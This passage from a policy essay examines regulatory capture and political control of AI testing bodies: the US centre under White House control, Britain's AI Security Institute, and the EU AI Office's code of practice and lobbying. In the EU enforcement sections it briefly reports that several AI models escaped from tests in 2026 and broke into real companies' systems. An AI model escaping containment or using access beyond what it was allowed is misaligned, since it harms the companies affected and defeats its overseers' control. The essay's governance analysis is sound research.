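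Companies complain that the process has become too slow. Industry groups want changes to the Transparency Regulation, and EFSA admitted in FoodNavigator's *EFSA wants to get ‘faster and smarter’* (2025) that it needed to speed up. At its June 2026 management board meeting, staff presented plans to give applicants more advice, insist on better applications and pause the review clock less often. Board members supported faster work as long as it didn't weaken the science or the agency's independence. Better applications could save time without reducing safety, but the FDA's experience with deadlines is a reason to check how shorter reviews affect quality.

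The reforms also gave governments a larger role in the agency. The EU selected the old board's 15 members for their experience and scientific background. The minutes of that June meeting, EFSA (2026), list representatives of all 27 member states, alongside members from Parliament, the Commission, consumer and environmental groups, farmers and industry. The board appoints the scientists on the panels, so governments can now influence the panels' opinions indirectly, though they can't dictate them. A single government that wanted friendlier scientists would need support from other countries' representatives.

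## The American AI testing centre under direct political control

The president's staff can direct the US government's centre for testing AI models from day to day. The centre therefore has almost none of the protection that EFSA's scientists have, whose conclusions no single government can dictate. If critics of insulation are right, the public should be able to influence this centre more easily than most regulators, and AI companies should find it harder to influence.

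The Biden administration founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift of emphasis away from safety. By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), now uses it too.

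### Voluntary access and a small budget

The centre is the main government body that tests AI models before their release, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It looks for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and until June 2026 it published some of its findings. It also evaluates foreign models and is supposed to coordinate other federal agencies on AI risks.

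The centre tests AI models but can't forbid anything, so it isn't a regulator in the full sense. Developers hand over their models by agreement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from summer 2026, points out that neither the companies nor the rest of the government have any legal duty to heed the results. No statute sets out the centre's tasks, so the government could abolish or reassign them without a vote in Congress.

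The law does not make the centre independent, although ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The centre lacks all the main kinds of insulation, including a director protected from dismissal and guaranteed funding.

Published figures for its budget differ because they count different things. ABC News gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 and says the British body has almost six times as much. The centre gets $10 million from Congress's yearly budget, and it also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years:

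$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The smaller figure better reflects what the centre can count on, because the loan runs out.

The centre's lack of money complicates the comparison with insulated regulators. If it has had little effect on AI companies, the reason could be political control, underfunding, a lack of legal powers, or all three.

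### Three directors and no reports

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, a frontier AI developer. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen safeguards on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed Burns out over his ties to the company, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to dislike of Anthropic.

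One reasonable objection to Burns was that he would have had to judge his former employer's models. EFSA has a waiting period for scientists with industry ties to prevent this kind of conflict of interest. But the reports describe a feud with one company rather than a general rule about industry ties, and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, remained the centre's head of AI safety.

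Chris Fall replaced Burns. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would let the centre test new models for security flaws before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on AI. The order asks developers to submit new models for review but doesn't require them to.

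After the president signed the order in June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. The centre continued to test models internally. The section on AI threats in a national-security memo from the same period named security officials but not the centre. Some people in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

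Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check how much control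 the White House has taken.

By then even the chain of command was unstable. The administration replaced Cairncross on 19 November, and Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* quotes a person familiar with the change as saying he lacked the credentials for the job. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, temporarily took over Cairncross's duties. Clayton also chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to Stan's (2026) *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

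### Muted findings or a stronger voice

Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The White House has a motive, because the president has said he wants American companies to lead in AI, and an opportunity, because nobody outside the government now sees the results. But no source reports that officials have changed a finding, and publication may have stopped for another reason.

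Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted security to count for more when the government evaluates models. AI analysts quoted by Hindustan Times thought companies might fear that security officials would judge a model too risky and delay its release. On this account, the White House took work away from the centre in order to be stricter.

OpenAI's behaviour fits that account. It told administration officials that the centre was important and should keep its power, and publicly called for the centre to get more money and support. A company that expected the White House to be lenient would have had less reason to do so. OpenAI may want competent testing, or it may prefer familiar civilian testers, who can't block a release, over security officials, who might. There is the same doubt about why the gas companies asked for state regulators a century ago.

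There is little evidence so far for the opposite view, that staff who work close to the president will have more influence and perhaps more money. Bagley wanted to put his watchdog for capture in the White House for a similar reason. The Associated Press still put the centre's budget at $10 million in November, and one of the two officials who were supposed to oversee the staff after their move lost his job less than six weeks after the plan became public. A centre that depends on the favour of particular officials has to win support again whenever they leave.

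The centre's secrecy does more damage than its reporting line to the president. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, also answers to the president, but it publishes its results, so outsiders can object if it goes easy on a manufacturer. Officials at the AI centre could ignore a worrying result, for good reasons or bad, and nobody else would know. The staff also cannot build the kind of scientific reputation that has sometimes restrained the FDA.

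The administration has also withheld information about the testing system as a whole. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for documents on the voluntary framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents.

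### The order against Anthropic

Political control has also hurt a frontier developer. In June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Mythos's ability to carry out cyberattacks had alarmed officials. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

The centre's evaluators seem to have tested the Anthropic model a few days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer reports that their evaluations had little influence on the decision. It describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

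The episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that "the industry" controls the government. An administration that did whatever the industry wanted would not have blocked the best products of one of the largest AI companies. Mythos may also have been dangerous, in which case the order protected the public.

But a company that wants to avoid such an order learns to build ties with the president's circle, because good test results may not help. That gives industry a stronger reason to seek political influence. The incentive may also work against safety, since Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to remove safeguards. Insulated testers might also have recommended restrictions on Mythos, but they would have had to defend them with evidence about the model, which Anthropic could have disputed.

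### An early map of industry influence

In January and February 2024, before these events, Wei and colleagues asked experts how AI companies influence American policy. They held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, mostly with people from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. One interviewee was a current congressional staffer and another was a former one. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence and asked whether any were missing and which mattered most at the time.

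| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems, standards or measures and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
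| Status | Officials' deference to technical skill or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping what the press reports | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the bodies that set standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

These counts measure how many experts recognised a channel, not how much it changed policy. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. None thought companies were trying to change how the government organises its regulators, and only three discussed the use of rules against competitors.

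One interviewee said that companies set the agenda by arguing about technical details, which they know better than anyone else and can support with more statistics. In this interviewee's view, a legislator who accepts those terms has probably already lost. Another interviewee thought that officials mirror the views of technology executives because they want to be near "the cool tech CEO".

Campaign money and personal access have both grown as channels of industry influence since then. Only four interviewees had named campaign money, but it became one of the industry's most visible tools in 2026. One expert had expected this and pointed to a 2023 announcement by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". Investors and executives now also advise the president directly.

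Sacks, a venture capitalist, is the best-known example. He served as the White House's "AI czar" and later advised it from outside. He warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, whoever ran the tests. Investors in AI companies stand to lose money from such delays, but the warning could still be correct. Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was another top adviser on AI policy. Scott Kupor, one of the four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force, is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

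Sacks has also accused the largest developers of seeking rules that keep rivals out. In July 2026 officials were debating whether to restrict cheap Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. He called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open competitors. Stigler's theory would predict the behaviour he alleges, but Sacks comes from a part of the industry that may gain if the two companies lose.

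### Staff who move in both directions

Burns and Christiano had both worked for frontier developers. This was probably unavoidable, since few people outside those companies have worked on the most advanced models. Transformer credits the centre with some of the best technical staff in Washington. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible specialists had ties to the industry or wanted to join it later.

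People also leave government for AI companies. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public list of former Biden officials who have done so. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) introduced the list in August. In the 2024 interviews, experts mentioned a senior aide to the Senate majority leader who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at that senator's first AI forum.

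As with the FDA's reviewers, such moves don't show whether anyone was lenient in the hope of a job. The centre's secrecy also prevents researchers from comparing evaluators' verdicts with their later careers.

Fear of dismissal may influence evaluators at this centre more than the hope of a job in industry. An evaluator who saw the White House remove a director after four days might reasonably consider politicians' wishes before those of any future employer.

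### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of super PACs spent most of the AI industry's campaign money. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate their spending with candidates.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 to seek light federal regulation. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First started some months later to oppose it and supports stricter rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a non-profit linked to the Public First network, on the condition that the money did not go to elections.

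NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending at more than $63 million and Leading the Future's at no less than $54 million. Public First, which wanted stricter rules, spent slightly more, but both groups depended on people who had made their money in technology. This election doesn't fit accounts of regulation that assume the industry wants a single thing.

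Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million to stop him. His defeat in June was a warning to other legislators who might write such laws, although the group backing him had spent more.

Leading the Future lost some of its donors because of the victory. Brockman had given it $25 million in 2026 and planned to give the same amount again, but he withdrew the second gift after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not donate again. Employees are an unusual source of restraint on political donations, and they wouldn't have this influence in an industry where workers were easier to replace.

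Both networks then mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found from federal records that, by late October, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. This makes their success rates nearly meaningless. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the count, and Public First's won 10 of 17. Suppose that a committee backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who have a 50% chance. Even if its money changes nothing, it can expect this many winners:

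(40 × 0.95) + (8 × 0.5) = 42

Groups linked to Leading the Future took few gambles, and most failed. They spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. They also backed Laurie Buckhout in a North Carolina primary, which she lost after a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules spent $612,000 against her.

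Totals that combine crypto and AI spending make the AI groups' defeat look bigger than it was. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races that had a result by the next morning. Crypto and AI committees had backed the losing side in nine of them, spending $74.7 million on those losses. But crypto companies spent more than $64 million of that on one Senate race in Ohio, and the AI groups' spending that White lists for the nine lost races comes to only about $7 million.

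Rich individuals also gave far more than the AI committees spent. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Some of this money may also be counted in the committees' budgets, and donors this large usually want many things from a government besides AI policy.

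Money didn't buy reliable allies either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Its supporters may still get what they want, because blocking a law takes less support than passing one. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, a federal AI law normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. The president can also veto it.

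### Whether voters acted as a check

Voters paid far more attention to AI in 2026 than they do to most subjects of technical regulation. In an NBC exit poll that NDTV Profit cites, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56% told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were "crucial" or "a major factor" in how they voted. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against technology companies, won control of Congress.

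This supports the premise that voters push for stricter rules. It also shows that AI can become important to voters before a catastrophe, because data centres, lost jobs and a series of AI-enabled hacks made its effects visible.

The 56% figure is hard to interpret, however, because it combines AI with data centres. A voter who fears a higher power bill may have no opinion on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Voters can also call an issue a major factor without ranking it above the cost of living. Democrats gained almost everywhere in 2026, so it is hard to know how many of their victories were due to AI. A politician who wins a seat because of opposition to a data centre has a clear reason to oppose data centres but a much weaker one to ask about evaluation reports.

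Legislators seem to have taken notice. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. Senator Ed Markey promised to send technology executives many subpoenas.

But the centre answers to the president, who wasn't on the ballot and can't run for another term. Angry voters therefore have to influence it through Congress, which can hold hearings, demand documents and change the centre's budget once Democrats take over in January 2027. Bills to give the centre a legal basis had stalled before the election.

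Direct control has so far given voters little influence over the centre. The White House removed Burns, halted the reports and planned to bring senior officials in-house for reasons internal to the administration, while public concern about AI was rising. As in Besley and Coate's model, a presidential election bundles AI with many other issues, so a president can ignore most voters on AI with little electoral risk. They propose electing the regulator separately, but that would be a strange way to choose the head of a testing laboratory.

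### The better-funded British institute

Like the American centre, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has few formal protections. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers, and ministers could presumably redirect it. It also hires from the frontier developers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before coming to lead AISI's research.

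Even so, the British institute appears to have more influence than the American centre. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the institute and none found by the centre. The institute's work also informs British regulation, and it cooperates with the government's cyber-security agency. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute's interim director since September 2025 came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

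Transformer argues for a stronger American centre and is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports AI safety work, so it has reasons to stress the contrast with the British institute. The American centre may also have found weaknesses that the government kept secret. Still, the British institute has more than three times the staff, and American developers give it access although it belongs to a foreign government.

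Closeness to politicians can therefore give a testing body influence, as supporters of the White House's changes hope. In Britain, that closeness came with funding, and the institute's chief technology officer advised the prime minister while keeping her job at the institute. The American centre began reporting to the White House but got neither a permanent director nor a larger regular budget.

The British institute's results often reach the public through documents that developers write, so a company can decide how to describe the flaws the institute found. Ministers could stop the institute from publishing its own account, much as the White House did to the American centre in June, and no statute would prevent them.

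## The EU AI Office and its code of practice

Unlike the American and British testing centres, the European Union's AI Office can keep a frontier model off the market as well as examine it. The Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, against the developers of general-purpose models, and voters have less control over it than over any other current AI enforcer. Its first large task was to organise the drafting of a code of practice that spells out what the law requires of those developers. Campaigners say that the companies used their access to weaken the code.

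### Far from voters, close to commissioners

The office is part of DG CNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, whereas EFSA is a separate agency. The AI Act gives enforcement power to the Commission, which acts through the office. The office has no budget guaranteed by law, and the Commission can move the office's head to another post. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, can set the office's priorities.

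The commissioners are well insulated from voters. National governments nominate them and the European Parliament approves them for five years, but the EU's treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it has never done so. A European who wanted stricter tests of AI models would have to vote on that issue in an election mostly about other issues, and then hope that the winners chose commissioners who agreed.

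The office is therefore insulated from voters and national governments, but not from commissioners, who also want investment and good trade relations. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that Virkkunen promised in February 2025 that the code would not create "any extra burden". Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, wants the Commission to guarantee the office "operational independence", according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

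The office's place in the Commission also exposes it to pressure unrelated to AI. In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies, and in April its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code. Commissioners have to weigh a fine on an American developer against the possible cost to European exporters, which an agency that only judged AI models would not have to do. Insulating the office from European voters does not block this pressure, because it comes from another country's government.

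### Powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the office gained the power to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. National authorities enforce most of the rules on other AI systems.

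Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether these powers cover a model that its developer is still testing. Benifei and three other members of Parliament argue that the rules do not cover such models. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replies that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and the EU's market suffers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts are also unsure how far the powers extend. The question is urgent because several models escaped from tests in 2026 and broke into real companies' systems.

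### A thousand participants and a separate room

The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms and leaves the details to the code. Corporate Europe Observatory also attributes this to lobbying. It says Parliament, the national governments and the Commission weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose models in a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023, and left important protections to a voluntary code. If so, elected politicians made the first concession, before the AI Office existed.

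The drafting went as follows:

1. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups and write the text.
2. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups commented at large meetings and in writing.
3. Companies that build general-purpose models also attended separate workshops with the chairs.
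4. The chairs released three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each.
5. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. In August the Commission and a board of national representatives approved it.

The chairs were closer to Alesina and Tabellini's ideal official than most regulators are. They were scientists and lawyers with reputations among their peers, and they weren't running for office. But they relied on others to explain how developers test their models and to sort through comments from a thousand participants.

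Campaigners complain mainly about the separate workshops. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the other participants were promised minutes of these workshops but never received them. At the general meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and the office normally considered the ten most popular. They couldn't write comments during the meeting and could speak only if called on. Campaign groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

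*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission denied giving technology companies more access than others. Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google's complaint and the claim that companies had more access could both be accurate, since developers were a small minority in the general meetings but had the chairs' attention in the workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include campaign groups.

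The chairs had a good reason to meet the developers separately, because nobody can write workable rules for testing a model without knowing how its developer tests it now. But that doesn't explain why the other participants couldn't read the minutes. Access to them would have let outside scientists check what the developers had told the chairs.

The Commission also hired three organisations to support the drafting. Wavestone, a French consultancy, won a Microsoft "partner of the year" award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services built on large developers' models. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, takes membership fees from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Insiders said that the three prepared meetings and summarised written comments. With so many comments, a busy chair may read only the summary, but nobody has shown that a summary was slanted. Christoph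 Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem.

### What changed between drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory compared the second draft of the code, from December 2024, with the third, from March 2025. Its examples come from both the safety and copyright chapters.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
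|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risks and loss of human control | Developers must assess them | Unchanged |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Developers must assess it | Moved to a list of optional risks |
| Copyright in data obtained from others | Developers must check it with "due diligence" | Developers make reasonable efforts to get information |
| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Forbidden | Developers make reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output |

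The safety chapter kept its duties concerning catastrophes but weakened those concerning fundamental rights. CDT, a digital rights group, objects in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the third draft also made it optional to consider privacy risks. A developer had to consider an optional risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced abilities, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it met those conditions.

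Developers also resisted outside evaluation of their models. A person who worked on the code for a non-profit group said this resistance was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The office was still asking about independent external evaluations in its first requests to developers in 2026. At that time, the Commission still counted threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that the most advanced developers must address, so the third draft didn't remove these threats from supervision altogether. Corporate Europe Observatory identifies no rule that became stricter, but it was looking for concessions to industry and published its report before the final version of the code came out.

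The best evidence of lobbying is about discrimination. Google and Microsoft each asked national governments, in identical words, to support moving it to the optional list, and the third draft did so. But there was also a legal argument for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. CDT considers this reading too narrow and points out that the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

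### Refusing to sign

In the last months of drafting, the companies' most useful bargaining tool was the threat not to sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, say the Commission gave a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had until recently been a director at the Commission, so he knew how it worked, though he was arguing for a stricter code. He and Oueslati thought that some officials had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it, which let companies use the threat to demand changes.

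The threat not to sign should have been weak, because the law also binds companies that don't sign. They have to find another way to show that they comply, which takes more work. Suppose that following the code costs a developer €10 million, while complying and proving it another way costs €13 million. The developer should sign, even if a stricter code raised the cost of following it to €12 million.

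Now suppose the company sees only a 50% chance that the office will insist on such proof, and expects to pay nothing otherwise. Its expected cost outside the code falls to €6.5 million, so it will sign only if the chairs weaken the code until signing costs no more than that. If companies don't expect the office to enforce the law, it has to offer them an easier code. In 2025 the office was still a year away from having the power to fine anyone. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission still had more leverage than it used, because it could have made the code the official standard without any signatures.

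By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the leading French developer, Mistral, had committed to signing the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Amazon signed as well. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta had said in early 2025, well before the text was final, that it wouldn't sign without significant changes.

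These choices suggest that safety was not the main obstacle for most developers. Several already had safety policies that covered similar dangers, while the copyright chapter threatened their supply of training data. A safety chapter that suits the largest developers could still be good, but it could also mainly burden smaller rivals, which is the older kind of capture that Stigler described.

### How much of this is capture

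The code's history only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The AI Act is a better benchmark for the public interest than an earlier draft of the code, because the chairs may have put more in that draft than they expected to keep, or simply made mistakes. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes a letter in which members of Parliament accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law that elected legislators had agreed. In the clearest example, the Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, but the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. Comparing the code with the Act shows how far it departs from what legislators wanted, but doesn't show that the public is less safe.

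The matching lobby papers are good evidence that the companies intended to change the text. It is harder to show that the companies caused the change, because the Commission had its own reasons to be lenient with developers. It had made European competitiveness a priority and was under pressure from Washington. The legal argument about discrimination may also have convinced the chairs, in which case the companies' influence would have been honest persuasion.

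In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), a broader study, Birhane, Angius and colleagues reach a more alarming conclusion with weaker evidence. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of industry influence, in five categories, from earlier research and media reports. They then marked each passage in 100 news articles that described one of the mechanisms. They used 25 articles to test the list and the other 75, all from Reuters, to see which mechanisms were most common. They found 249 instances, or about 2.5 per article. The most common categories were influence over public debate and the evasion or disputed interpretation of existing laws. The usual justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

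The list is a useful guide to what to look for, and it is broader than the one Wei and colleagues showed their interviewees. But a count of news reports measures what journalists notice. A public speech against regulation is easy to report, while a private workshop without published minutes may never appear in the news. The count also can't distinguish successful lobbying from failed lobbying, and it includes copyright and labour violations that need not involve a regulator. Birhane and colleagues state that they don't measure how much capture occurs, so their call to treat it as an emergency rests on other grounds.

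The history of the code also does not show that insulation was to blame. Elected members of Parliament objected to the weaker drafts, which supports critics of insulation. But national governments, which answer to voters more directly than the Commission does, were pushing in the industry's direction. Google and Microsoft lobbied them, and Valori's *Conflitto di interessi a Bruxelles* (2026) reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, later called for lighter regulation of industrial AI, as the manufacturer Siemens wanted.

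### Who can object

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, and can ask the office to demand information from a developer. EFSA's scientists write the agency's conclusions, but this panel can only advise, and the office may do nothing. The Commission also selects the members. The panel's influence will depend on whether outsiders learn of its warnings, since ignoring a public alert would embarrass the office.

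Parliament can attract plenty of publicity but has few suitable powers to check the Commission. In June 2026 the Commission named Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, as its unpaid special envoy for industrial AI. He advises Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. About 40 members of Parliament demanded to know how the Commission would prevent one company from gaining privileged influence, according to Dagens PS's *Kritik mot danskt AI-sändebud i EU* (2026). The Commission refused to give members some documents about the appointment. Parliament could dismiss all the commissioners, but few members would do that over one adviser.

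Although Snabe doesn't run the AI Office and Siemens is not a leading developer of general-purpose models, he advises the people who direct the office. Valori also reports that he still owned shares worth more than $4 million in technology companies he had recently advised. According to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates Siemens chair's appointment as AI envoy* (2026), the Commission's defence is that his report will be public and open to scrutiny. Outsiders could then judge his written advice, but not what he says in meetings.

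The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment on 10 September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, 2026). Another inquiry, from February 2026, concerns the energy rule. The Commission's position is that it can only decide whether the code as a whole is adequate (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, 2026). On that view, it could not correct a single clause that departed from the law, so a concession the chairs had made to industry would stand unless the Commission rejected the entire code. The Ombudsman can make the Commission explain itself but can't order it to change anything.

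Courts mostly protect against a regulator that is too strict. A developer can ask the EU's courts to cancel or reduce a fine, but a citizen who thinks the office should have fined the developer usually can't get a hearing, because EU law generally lets people challenge a decision only if it affects them individually.

The EU's lobbying register and published lists of meetings help outsiders see who has access, but the lists leave out what the participants said. Campaigners calculated from these records that nearly 70% of the Commission's meetings were with companies or trade associations. Siemens spent at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying and met the Commission more than once every two weeks. The industry share is lower than the 95% that Wagner and her colleagues found for the US Environmental Protection Agency, though the two figures measure different kinds of contact.

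### The first requests

In late August 2026 the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes two sets of requests, one about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. A misleading or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

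OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's break-ins after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In September, Regnier said it was "high time" for such companies to get their house in order and mentioned that the Commission could restrict or even recall their models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

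The AI Office's first requests for information are firmer than its earlier conduct. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, calls the office's supervision before August "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). An agency that had given in to the companies could easily have justified accepting their voluntary documents instead. But demanding information is much easier than recalling a model that European businesses use, and by early December the office had announced no fine or recall. Campaigners accuse von der Leyen of personally delaying a separate fine on Google. The Commission did fine Google €890 million in July 2026 under its digital competition law, so its political caution has limits.

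Staffing may restrict the office more than politics does. It employs about 125 people. Even if all of them worked on the replies from 30 companies, that would be only about four per company, and many have other duties, including promoting AI in Europe. Benifei and Harshvardhan Pandit, one of Birhane's co-authors, both say the office needs more technical staff. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, through which it could learn facts that developers leave out without taking much staff time.

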